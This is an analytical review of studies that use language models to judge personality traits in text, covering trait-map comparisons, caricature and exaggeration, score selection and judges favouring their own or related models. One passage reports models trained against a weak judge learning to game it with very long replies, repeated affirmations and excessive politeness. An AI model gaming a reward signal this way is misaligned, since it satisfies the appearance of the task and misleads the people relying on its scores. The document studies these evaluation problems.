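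*Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (August 2026) found that similarity of meaning predicted people's answers, but much better with some models than with others. *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) sorted 2,818 trait adjectives by their embeddings and found that the groups mostly followed basic features of the words, not psychological traits. Trait words alone, without people using them to describe someone, may therefore not be enough to produce the Big Five.

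Some characteristics occur together in people without being similar in meaning. Yanitski and Westbury cite a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one group based on people's answers, plausibly because they share bodily causes, but not based on the wording. A model could learn of such a link from medical texts, but not from the definitions of the words.

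### Comparing a model's trait map with people's

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether a language model internally represents personality the way people do. It compares a table built from human ratings with one built from the model's internal activity.

The human ratings came from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters from 1 to 100 between opposite words, such as placing Hermione Granger between "cowardly" and "brave". The dataset contains 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 characters. The researchers dropped scales that weren't about personality, such as age or occupation, and scales on which few characters scored high or low, keeping 414 scales and 2,000 characters. They averaged the ratings for each character on each scale, then correlated every pair of scales across characters to produce the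 human trait matrix. If people see the same characters as both kind and forgiving, those two traits correlate strongly.

The model was Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The researchers told it to play a character known for one end of a scale, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning", and to respond to various scenarios. GPT-4.1-mini judged the replies and filtered out those that didn't clearly show the trait. The researchers then recorded Qwen's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For each scale, they subtracted the average activations at one end from those at the other, which gave a list of 3,584 numbers representing the trait. They correlated these lists with one another to produce a matching matrix for the 385 scales with enough usable replies.

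The two matrices correlated at 0.77, while shuffling the traits at random would give a correlation near zero. Near-synonyms explain only a little of the match, since the correlation was still 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs of traits that people treat as almost interchangeable.

The character names are more suspect, because the researchers chose the five characters whom volunteers had rated highest or lowest on each scale, so the human ratings helped determine the prompts. Qwen's training data may also have included a good deal about characters such as Petyr Baelish. On the 220 scales where the researchers could compare methods, the match was 0.775 with names and traits in the prompt and 0.635 with traits alone. The lower figure is the better estimate of what Qwen associates with the trait words. It is still high, but it leaves out many scales with a harmful end, because Qwen often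 failed to act out traits such as cruelty when the prompt named no character.

Geng and colleagues also found that two main dimensions accounted for 59 percent of the variation in Qwen's trait representations. One separated knowledgeable and diligent from ignorant and lazy, and the other separated warm and forgiving from cold and vengeful. These are the competence and warmth dimensions that Rosenberg found in people's judgments in 1968.

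The human matrix records shared impressions of characters, not their "true" dispositions, as Geng and colleagues say, so comparing Qwen with it doesn't show that Qwen knows what people are like. When they split the raters into two random halves, the halves produced almost identical matrices (0.998), which shows that the impressions are very consistent, not that they are accurate. Most volunteers rated only about 20 random combinations of character and trait, so one person's wish to be consistent can't explain much of the pattern, but a stereotype that all the volunteers share could. Writers may also give characters traits that audiences expect to find together.

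The result therefore supports both the view that the model has learned how traits go together in people's behaviour and the view that it has learned the stereotype of how they do. Researchers could separate the two by testing traits that people believe go together but that don't in observed behaviour, and checking which pattern the model matches. The study also covers only one small model, and a matching internal map doesn't show that Qwen uses the map when it writes or judges text.

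A further test gives a hint of how stereotype and character can differ. The researchers fed Qwen lines spoken by 256 characters whom they had not used in the prompts, and compared its activations with the trait representations. The profiles correlated with human ratings at a median of 0.33 on all 385 scales, and at 0.40 on the 195 scales where Qwen's matrix had matched the human one most closely. Even on those 195 scales, the correlation was negative for 7 percent of characters. Geng and colleagues attribute these failures to characters whose speech doesn't match their personality. For Little John, the method picked up what they call his "speech persona". His blunt lines made him look cold and self-interested, whereas people who know the story rate him as a warm companion.

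### Matching a definition and interpreting behaviour

A judge can match a text to a definition, as when the rubric lists "sociable" and the reply contains "I love meeting new people". It can also infer a trait from what someone does, as when a person with a free evening phones three friends. Matching mostly requires knowing what words mean, whereas inference requires some idea of what other people would have done in the same situation, because behaviour that almost everyone would show is weak evidence about anyone's personality.

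In *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment*, Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2025) had ten psychology graduate students and small embedding models match questionnaire items to the Big Five. One questionnaire mostly uses trait words ("talkative") and the other describes behaviour. The students matched 72 percent of the trait-word items correctly and just over 80 percent of the behavioural items. A standard English model did better on trait words, with 80 percent correct against 70 percent on behaviour. A model specially trained on personality questionnaires reached 97.5 percent on trait words but only 72 percent on behaviour.

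These models are far weaker than the chat models that researchers now use as judges, and each questionnaire contributed at most 50 items. The best model also scored within a few points of the students on the behavioural items. The study shows that a model can be much better with trait words than at recognising behaviour, but it does not show that this is true of current judges.

Evidence on chat models is patchier. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) found that the best model's estimates of whether speakers were generally trusting correlated at only 0.15 with the speakers' own answers, and noted that people often imply such traits without stating them. Contreras found that judges' agreement with human raters about single replies was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference.

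### What an accurate judgment requires

The psychologist David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model sets out four steps that must all succeed for a judgment of a trait to be accurate. The person must do something relevant to the trait, the behaviour must be available to the judge, the judge must detect it, and the judge must use it correctly. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) applies the model to written text.

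Suppose Anna, an introvert, works in sales. She greets every client warmly, jokes in meetings and writes, "Can't wait to see you all at the conference!" At the conference she eats lunch alone and skips the dinner. A judge has to score her extraversion from her work messages.

- Relevance: the job requires Anna to be friendly to clients, and an extravert in the same job would do the same. What she does when she is free to choose is much more relevant.
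- Availability: her lunch alone leaves no trace in the messages. One message, however, reads, "I'll skip the dinner and catch up on email."
- Detection: the judge has to notice this line among several hundred cheerful ones.
- Utilisation: the judge has to give less weight to the cheerfulness, since it comes with the job, and more to the skipped dinner, since Anna chose it. It should also remain cautious, because she may simply have had a lot of email.

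A judge that matches the messages to "sociable, energetic, talkative" will give Anna a 5. That score fairly describes how she comes across at work, but it is a poor guide to how she spends a free evening. A more capable judge could notice the skipped dinner and lower the score, but no judge can take the lunch into account if it isn't in the transcript.

Persona experiments often have a more basic problem with relevance. Like Anna's job, the instruction to be outgoing gives the target a reason to sound sociable, however it would otherwise behave. Behavioural tasks can avoid this by leaving the target free to choose.

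### Asking judges to score cues

If judges rely too much on overall impressions, researchers could ask them to find specific behaviour before scoring the trait. *Personality Auto-Scoring with Large Language Models Using a Realistic Accuracy Model* tried this with interviews of 521 people, comparing prompts based on Funder's model with plain requests for a score.

In 218 job interviews, scores from the cue-based prompts agreed better with human ratings than scores from the other kind of prompt. In 303 interviews about people's life stories, the two kinds did about equally well. One possible reason is that the job interviews asked applicants to describe what they had done in particular situations, which gave the models more behaviour to find. The cues the models picked out overlapped only moderately with those people had marked, so models and people can reach similar scores for partly different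 reasons. Better agreement with human raters also doesn't show that the scores became better at predicting what the applicants would do.

*Perception or Prejudice?* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models that give the right score have noticed the relevant behaviour. Each of 27 models rated the speakers in 1,104 short videos on the Big Five and answered multiple-choice questions about what the speakers did, such as when an expression changed or which gesture supported a trait. On average, models failed most of the questions for 51 percent of the videos on which they got most of the ratings right. The paper calls this share the "prejudice rate".

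The rate was 88 percent for GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, but averaged about 15 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The weakness may be shrinking quickly as models improve, and results from older judges may not hold for newer ones.

"Prejudice" is also a strong word for what the test measured. Some questions asked the model to locate an action within the picture, and the models answered only 31 percent of those correctly. A model could see a smile and use it sensibly but still fail to locate it in the frame. The ratings treated as correct were crowd workers' impressions of the same 15-second clips, so even a perfect score would only show agreement with those impressions.

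Finding the cues did not guarantee a good rating either. In 59 percent of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Flash answered most of the questions about a video correctly, it still got most of the ratings wrong. In Funder's terms, it often detected the behaviour but did not use it as the crowd workers had. Asking a judge to list cues may help with detection without solving this problem.

A list of cues can also reintroduce the stereotype. If the rubric lists enthusiasm, exclamation marks and eagerness to meet strangers, the party reply still gets a 5, and the judge can cite all three cues as evidence. Cues are useful only if someone has checked that they go with the trait in actual behaviour, and a cue that indicates the trait in people may not indicate it in language models.

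## Exaggerated trait displays and the judges that reward them

A caricature makes its subject easier to identify by exaggerating distinctive features, such as a politician's large ears, rather than distorting features at random. Language models can similarly exaggerate a persona's traits. This matters for personality research because a judge probably looks for the same signs of a trait that the target exaggerates.

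### How CoMPosT measures caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed an early way to measure caricature in text written by language models. They tested GPT-4 on demographic and political personas, not personality traits, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. To find out whether GPT-4 caricatures nonbinary people when the topic is computers, for example, the method compares three sets of texts:

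- the simulation: a nonbinary person's forum comments about computers
- default-persona text: comments about computers by "a person"
- default-topic text: a nonbinary person's comments on no particular topic

A simple classifier first tries to tell the simulation from the default-persona text. If it can't, the simulation isn't a caricature. If it can, the method looks for words that distinguish the default-topic text from the default-persona text. These words define an axis that runs, in this case, from talking about computers to talking about being nonbinary. The exaggeration score is the simulation's position on that axis:

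exaggeration = (s − a) / (b − a)

Here s, a and b are the average similarities of the simulation, the default-persona text and the default-topic text to the axis. With invented values of −0.20 for a, 0.40 for b and 0.25 for s, the score is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which places the simulation three-quarters of the way from an ordinary comment about computers to a generic statement of identity.

Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas and generated 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic. In forum comments, GPT-4 caricatured nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas most, and men and women least. General, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships produced more caricature than specific ones, and making the health topic more specific reduced it. If the same is true of traits, a vague question is a poor test of an "extraverted" target because it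 gives the target little to write about besides its extraversion.

A text can get a low caricature score and still contain stereotypes. For instance, GPT-4's simulated women enthused about a new vacuum cleaner, yet their scores were among the lowest.

### What later work has added

*CoMPosT* compares a model's text only with other text by the same model, so it can't show how far a persona departs from real people. *Shachi* (2025), a toolkit for social simulations, re-ran the method as a benchmark task, but with the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

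In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from people's answers to a large American election survey, had the personas answer some of the same questions, and compared the results with the people's own answers. Given the full persona description, GPT-4o-mini exaggerated the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party by 15 points on a 100-point scale.

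Some of the exaggeration came from how the researchers turned survey answers into prompts. If a respondent rated a group 90 or more, the prompt said "You love" that group, and a rating of 10 or less became "You hate". Removing these statements brought the gap down to the survey's level. But the personas still credited their own party with every good quality on the list and the other party with every bad one until the researchers also removed the party label.

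Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience. A survey records a person's position on a subject but not how much they care about it, and a persona prompt turns each answer into an instruction that always applies. Trait prompts may have the same effect. An extraverted person sends many messages that have nothing to do with extraversion, but a target told to be extraverted may show it in every reply.

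Two papers disagree on whether more detailed personas help. Bhattacharyya and Singla (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that richer descriptions made personas more alike and often made simulations less faithful. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues for more detailed and realistic profiles, partly by comparing personas' test results with those of human populations. Both could be right, since personas can have realistic averages but differ too little from one another.

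A vivid display can also leave behaviour unchanged. *ANIMASK* (2026), which tested role play in simulated story worlds, describes a character, Isolde Varne, who places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When her persona called for force, she switched to a more cautious choice, and the model made the same switch without the persona. The study found that characters could portray their personas accurately in interviews and still make the decisions the default model would.

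### How a caricature earns a high score

A trait prompt names a trait and may say little else about the person. Some are already extreme. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the instruction for an "evil" character describes a man who finds "a deep, unsettling satisfaction in the pain he orchestrates". Given such a prompt, the target model fills its reply with the clearest signs of the trait, the judge finds them, and the score approaches the top of the scale.

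Rubrics often encourage exaggerated trait displays. A rubric in *PERSONA* runs from 0 for "trait not present" to 100 for "trait strongly present". One in *Video2Roleplay* (2025), a study of role-playing models, gives its highest marks to replies that match a character's typical tone and catchphrases "without deviation". As worded, neither scale deducts marks for exaggeration.

Consider two more invented replies to the party invitation. The first is a caricature:

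"Yes!!! A whole room full of people I haven't met yet? That's my idea of heaven! I'll start the dancing, and I bet I'll know everyone's name by midnight!"

The other is something an outgoing person might plausibly write:

"Sure, what time? I'm at work until seven but I can come straight from there. Can I bring Priya? She just moved here and doesn't know anyone."

Suppose the judge scores both replies with the same rubric as before ("sociable, energetic, talkative"):

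| Rubric | Caricatured reply | Plausible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | Delight at meeting strangers, a promise to learn every name | Accepts at once and wants to bring a newcomer |
| Energetic | Exclamation marks, dancing, staying until midnight | Will come straight from work |
| Talkative | Gushes | Asks two practical questions |
| Likely score | 5 | 3 or 4 |

The caricature contains nearly everything in the definition. In the plausible reply, the judge has to infer the trait from what the writer does. A less outgoing person could also have written the plausible reply, so 3 or 4 is a reasonable score for how strongly it displays extraversion. But the caricature's higher score doesn't show that its writer is more extraverted, or that its prompt produces a better simulation of an extravert.

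The most recognisable text is often untypical. Suppose there are five signs of extraversion, and each appears independently in 40 percent of extraverts' messages and 10 percent of introverts' messages. All five signs are 1,024 (4⁵) times as likely to appear together in an extravert's message as in an introvert's, yet only about 1 percent of extraverts' messages contain all five. Extraverts' messages most often contain two signs, and exactly two signs are only about five times as likely in an extravert's message as in an introvert's. A target that writes as recognisably as possible will therefore write in a way that extraverts rarely do.

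### Evidence that generated text exaggerates

For *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (Alsadhan, 2026), six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, wrote short Arabic texts between December 2024 and March 2025. Each text reflected one Big Five trait without naming it. Alsadhan then trained classifiers to recognise the traits. A classifier trained and tested on the models' texts had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, of 0.83, while one trained and tested on human texts scored 0.45.

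There were more than twice as many model texts as human ones, which may have helped. But the classifier trained on human texts also did better on the models' texts (0.54) than on other human texts (0.45). This suggests the models made the traits easier to recognise, as caricature would. The labels on the human texts may also be less reliable, since people presumably didn't write them to show a particular trait.

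Alsadhan's results for emotions in English are harder to describe as exaggeration. Classifiers scored 0.77 on both human and model texts when trained on the same kind of text, but only about 0.2 when trained on one kind and tested on the other. The models apparently had their own conventions for showing emotion. GPT-4o's angry tweets were also far more cheerful in tone than people's, scoring 93 compared with 1 on a measure that runs from negative to cheerful.

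Alsadhan concludes that the models rely on "over-simplified or exaggerated stylistic cues". The evidence for simplification is strong, as human texts scored 8.5 on a measure of difficult vocabulary and GPT-4o's scored 1.0. The paper also reports that models sounded too sincere and self-disclosing for almost every emotion, but its figures show this clearly only for a few categories, such as irony, sarcasm and anticipation. Human texts about anger, fear, sadness, joy or surprise already scored 98 or more out of about 100.

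*Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) found a similar excess of sincerity in imitations of Walt Whitman. Whitman's own writing had a median score of 60 on the same measure, while imitations by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored between 84 and 93. These are old models, and the study measured literary style, not personality.

Evidence from newer models concerns how they understand emotions, not how they write. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, updated October 2026) asked 72 people and eight models to imagine themselves in 270 emotional situations and rate each on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was or how much effort it took. Predicting the emotion from these ratings gave an F1 score of 0.26 for people and between 0.63 and 0.80 for the models. People's ratings of different kinds of guilt, for instance, varied more than the models' did and overlapped more with their ratings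 of other emotions.

GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, two of the most capable models in the study, separated emotions most sharply, so the problem doesn't seem to be shrinking as models improve. The models also agreed with one another more than groups of people did, even when they came from different developers. If models have similarly neat ideas of personality traits, the model being graded would tend to write textbook examples and the judge would tend to expect them, but the study didn't test this.

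Models don't exaggerate every trait. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025), human readers couldn't detect neuroticism in text by models that had been told to show it. This may have been a limitation of earlier models, since the neuroticism prompt had a large effect on GPT-5.2 in the more recent study by Nagao and colleagues.

### Whether judges prefer exaggerated displays

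No published experiment appears to compare the scores judges give to exaggerated and subtle displays of the same trait when the displays are otherwise closely matched. The claim that judges reward exaggeration is therefore an inference from rubric wording and studies of related questions.

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, a model judge filtered out replies that didn't clearly show a trait. Four people checked 100 replies, including some that the judge had rejected, without seeing its scores. The judge had kept 82 percent of the replies in which people recognised the intended trait. Some of the 18 percent it rejected may have shown the trait subtly, but the paper doesn't report how strong those displays were.

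The same study found no benefit from choosing more extreme examples. On 112 trait scales, the match between the model's map of traits and people's was 0.864 with the usual cut-offs and 0.832 with only the ten most extreme replies at each end. The small drop could be due to noise from using fewer replies.

*PersonaEval* (2025) asked model judges to identify who was speaking in dialogue from novels, scripts and transcripts, and concluded that the models were not yet good enough to judge role play. If judges struggle with the cues in human dialogue, they may rely on more obvious ones. The study also found that reasoning ability mattered most, so newer judges may do better.

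A judge can also penalise exaggeration if the rubric gives grounds for it. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of giving small open models personas such as "sarcastic" or "loving", including activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes. In one example from the paper, a steered "sarcastic" model answered a question about vaccines with a long rant in capital letters that was unmistakably in character but barely made sense.

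Maiya and colleagues asked a judge, GLM 4.5 Air, which of two replies was more coherent, given the intended persona. The judge preferred models trained to have the persona over steered models in 78 to 94 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. It also preferred the trained models over models that had only a persona prompt, in 89 and 93 percent of comparisons for two models but only 57 percent for Gemma 3 4B. The researchers had the impression that Gemma exaggerated less when prompted, which might explain the weaker preference.

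The steered replies were often incoherent as well as exaggerated, so this is not a clean test of exaggeration. GLM 4.5 Air also wrote the example replies used to train the winning models, so it may have favoured its own style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce circularity. Still, the result suggests that a rubric that covers more than trait strength can change which replies win.

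### What happens when researchers select for the score

A judge's slight bias toward exaggeration may matter little when it scores a text once, but it matters more when a researcher uses the scores to choose prompts, replies or training data, because each round of selection favours whatever the judge scores highly.

*Profile-LLM* (2025) automates this for persona prompts. A language model is given earlier prompts ranked by score and has to write one that scores higher. Its instructions describe a good prompt as one that leads to output exhibiting a high level of the trait. It is also instructed to avoid naming the trait, but Alsadhan's results show that a model can make a trait easy to recognise without naming it.

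The path model from earlier can be used to estimate the effect. Suppose a researcher tries 64 persona prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winning prompt's score will be about 2.3 standard deviations above average. With the correlations in the starting example, its display of the trait will be about 2.1 standard deviations above average (0.9 × 2.3), but its behaviour only about 0.6 (0.27 × 2.3). Selection improves behaviour a little in this example, but most of the gain is in the display.

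Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, measured how much of such gains remained when a second judge scored the replies. Their personas were ways of giving advice, such as comforting or challenging, rather than Big Five traits. For each of 256 situations, one judge (Gemma 4) picked the best of 64 replies, and another (Qwen 3.5) scored the pick. When Gemma picked the replies closest in approach to a human adviser's, Qwen's scores improved only 28 percent as much as Gemma's. The figure was 56 percent when Gemma picked for general quality. The gap between the judges grew with the number of replies to choose from.

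Some of this gap is inevitable, since the highest of 64 scores is partly due to luck. The improvement in both judges' scores may not be real either, because the judges could share a stereotype. But optimising for a judge doesn't always produce such a gap. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model on Gemma's quality scores, Qwen's scores rose by about as much as Gemma's.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a weak judge, a small Qwen model, learned to please it with very long replies, repeated affirmations and excessive politeness. The researchers blocked some of these tricks, but adding a reward based on length led to new ones. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge. In a model meant to be agreeable, repeated affirmations and extreme politeness would be close to a caricature of the trait.

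Scoring replies one at a time can also hide repetition. *Towards Customized Multimodal Role-Play* (2026) reports that its models sometimes copied template-like replies from the training examples, and that these could still fit the character's personality. Its judge therefore evaluated 20 exchanges together and gave a separate score for variety. A similar check could catch an "extraverted" target that mentions dancing in every reply, but it could miss one that varies its clichés.

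### When a strong display is the right result

A strong display is legitimate when testing whether people can perceive an intended trait. For example, a study of how customers react to an extraverted chatbot won't work unless they notice that it is extraverted. Actors likewise exaggerate so that the back row can follow, and audiences don't take this as a claim about how people behave at home.

Nagao and colleagues, who use judge scores this way, cite earlier research in which models' personality judgments matched people's self-reports at least as well as ratings by familiar acquaintances did. They note that this research did not test traits shown in dialogue. Clear displays also help researchers who want to find a trait inside a model, since they need examples that plainly differ. If people check only the clearest cases, they can confirm that those cases are clear, but not that the judge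 can recognize subtler ones.

When a trait only has to be strong enough to notice, a researcher can set a pass mark, such as 4 out of 5, and treat every persona that reaches it as equally successful. Choosing a persona that scores 5 over one that scores 4 needs another reason, because the extra point may reflect only exaggeration.

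## Judges from the same model family as the target

A target may also get a high score because the judge is related to it. Studies of this problem describe three kinds of favouritism:

- Self-preference: a judge favours text it wrote itself, as when GPT-4o grades GPT-4o.
- Family preference: a judge favours text by a relative, as when GPT-5.4 grades GPT-4.1.
- Preference leakage: a judge favours a model that learned from text by the judge or one of its relatives, even if another company built that model.

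Preference leakage is the hardest to notice, because developers rarely disclose their training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Mistral 7B, a small model, on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then judged which copy answered new questions better. On average, each judge gave the copy trained on its own answers a win rate 23.6 percent above the mean of the two judges' rates. The figure was 8.9 percent when close relatives of GPT-4o and Gemini judged instead, and 2.8 percent with older relatives. It was about zero when Llama 3.3 took Gemini's place.

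The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from the copy trained on their own text, so the preference didn't depend on recognising it. In a follow-up, rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the effect. Leakage was greater for subjective tasks such as writing than for mathematics, which is a reason to worry about personality ratings. The persona-training study by Maiya and colleagues had such a link between judge and target.

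### Separating favouritism from quality

A Qwen judge may prefer another Qwen model's answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models that do well on a task also tend to judge answers to it accurately, so a strong model's preference for its own answers may be partly justified.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in *Who Judges Matters* to separate the two explanations. They used four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A candidate model from each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own text, so the experiment measured family preference rather than self-preference.

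A candidate's support from a judge is the share of comparisons it wins, with ties counted as half. Awuni and colleagues break down the average support that judge family j gives candidate family c as follows:

P(j,c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

- μ is the overall average, which is 0.5 because every comparison shares out one point.
- a_j is the judge's general generosity. It drops out here, since a judge that must pick winners can't be generous to everyone.
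- b_c is the candidate's general quality, as the whole panel sees it.
- γ_jc is any extra support that this judge gives this candidate. Family preference appears as a positive γ when j and c are the same family.

Comparing a judge's support for its own family f with its support for the others, within that judge's row of results, mixes bias with the quality term b_f. The quality terms add up to zero, so the other three average −b_f/3, and subtracting that from b_f gives 4/3 × b_f. The γ terms in the row also add up to zero, so the full difference is 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff), and so a good candidate makes its family's judge look biased, while a poor one hides real bias.

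The alternative is to keep the candidate fixed and compare judges. Since b_f is the same whoever is judging, it cancels and leaves 4/3 × γ_ff. The two methods give very different results, shown here as percentages:

| Family | Support from own family's judge | Same judge's average support for other families | Difference within the row | Other judges' average support for this family | Difference between judges |
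|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 | 50.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 46.0 | 16.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 48.6 | 5.7 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 50.1 | −0.4 | 42.1 | 7.6 |

Llama's last figure reflects unrounded data. The Qwen and Yi judges both gave models from their own family a lift of 7.6 points. Within their rows, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks fair because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's were the weakest. The row differences correlated at 0.95 with the candidates' overall strength. Across the four families, the average lift was 6.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

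This lift is the gap between a judge from the target's family and judges from the other families, which is larger than the gap between a same-family judge and a neutral one. When the Llama judge favours Llama answers, it takes support away from the other three families, which produces the factor of 4/3. γ itself averages only about 5 points.

Comparing a judge with a single rival can get the direction of its bias wrong. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with the combined verdict of three models from other families. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama's 52.3 percent of the time, whereas the Llama judge preferred Qwen's answers 50.0 percent of the time. Qwen seems to favour itself, but the combined verdict gave Qwen 54.5 percent, so by that measure Qwen underrated its own answers. The combined verdict also came from language models, although it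 agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

The size of the lift that Awuni and colleagues found is less certain than its direction. Reversing the order of the answers changed the judges' verdict in 55.4 percent of pairs. These pairs count as draws, which hides any family preference in them. The lift was 21.1 points among the remaining pairs, but those pairs come disproportionately from the steadier judges. Across 72 variations of the analysis, the lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

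### Is it quality or familiarity?

The panel's own estimate of quality could be wrong, so Awuni and colleagues also collected human verdicts. Two researchers, who didn't know which model had written which answer, agreed on a verdict for 266 pairs of answers, and 248 of these could be matched to judgments by all four families. In a regression on those pairs, the coefficient for sharing a family with the judge was 0.370 before the human verdict was added and 0.382 afterwards. If judges had favoured models from their own family because those models' answers were better by human standards, the coefficient should have fallen. However, the two researchers agreed only moderately, so they could have missed a subtler difference in quality.

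Familiarity explains more of the preference for models in the judge's own family. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and Awuni and colleagues recorded these probabilities for the first 400 characters of each answer. A typical token had a probability of about 50 percent when the writer belonged to the judge's family and 25 percent when it didn't. Adding this measure of familiarity to the full regression reduced the family coefficient by 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116. Sharing a family with the judge raised a candidate's odds of winning by about 35 percent before the adjustment and 12 percent after it.

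This does not mean that familiarity causes 61 percent of the bias. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the coefficients for technical reasons, and another property, such as a shared idea of good structure, could make text both more predictable and more appealing. A proper test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

Chen and colleagues came close to such a test when they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same lively style. Llama-3.1-8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The rewriting kept most of the meaning, so style probably accounts for a good part of the effect in that small model.

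In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found less support for familiarity as an explanation for self-preference. They measured how often judges passed answers that had failed a requirement. Even among the quarter of answers that judges found most predictable, judges made this mistake 1.48 times as often for their own answers as for those of unrelated models on programming tasks, but only 1.03 times as often on medical questions. Self-preference may therefore have different causes in different tasks.

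### Why the results differ between families

Pombal and colleagues also calculated the ratio for relatives' answers, leaving out the judge's own. A ratio above 1 means that the judge is too lenient with its relatives:

| Judge | Programming tests | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.18 | 1.06 |
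| Gemma 3 27B | 1.04 | 1.10 |

The Claude and Llama judges were too lenient with models from their own families on programming and too strict with them on medical conversations, so family preference can vary by task. The ratio for GPT-5 on programming is less alarming than it looks because it compares two small error rates, as that judge got 97 percent of its verdicts right. The medical conversations had no objective answers, so those results also depend on a majority vote by five models.

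Other studies give conflicting results for particular families. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, compared nine judges' scores with human ratings of more than 5,000 answers. GPT and Claude judges favoured their relatives, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Yet in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a related judge favoured answers by Llama 3 70B by 5.2 points more than human labels and unrelated judges would justify. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama judges favoured their relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge marked its relatives down by 2.8 points. The studies used different model versions, tasks and standards of quality, any of which could explain the conflicting results. Even if an earlier version of a judge showed no bias, a researcher can't assume that a later version has none.

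### Self-preference in medical answers

The most recent evidence on self-preference comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

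Ansari and colleagues suspected the scoring criteria might favour a certain style, so they removed them for 100 questions. Self-preference was just as strong, at 1.26 places. On another 200 questions, they showed the judges which model had written each answer, and self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Hiding the names therefore does little to prevent self-preference.

Judges ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show a family preference separate from self-preference. Doctors have not yet checked the rankings, and some judges may be right to rank their own answers higher.

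Whether a judge appears to favor its own answers can depend on whether researchers use rankings or scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. A strict judge can give its own answer a low score and still rank it above the others if it scores them even lower. Personality studies mostly use scores, so they have to separate a judge's general strictness from how it treats particular targets.

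### From better answers to trait scores

These studies measure which answers judges consider better, or whether an answer meets a requirement. They do not measure trait scores, and a preference for familiar text may not affect those scores.

Familiarity could raise a trait score in two ways. A judge might favor familiar text and rate it higher on any desirable trait, including warmth and reliability. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for accuracy, which suggests that judgments of manner may be vulnerable to this bias. A judge from the same family might also share the target's conventions for showing a trait, and so detect more signs of that trait.

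But familiarity could also have no effect. "More neurotic" doesn't mean "better", so a judge that favors familiar text would not obviously score it higher on neuroticism. A persona prompt may also change the target's style so much that its text is no longer familiar to a judge from the same family. And even if the judge adds half a point to everything the target writes, the difference between the target's extraverted and introverted personas stays the same.

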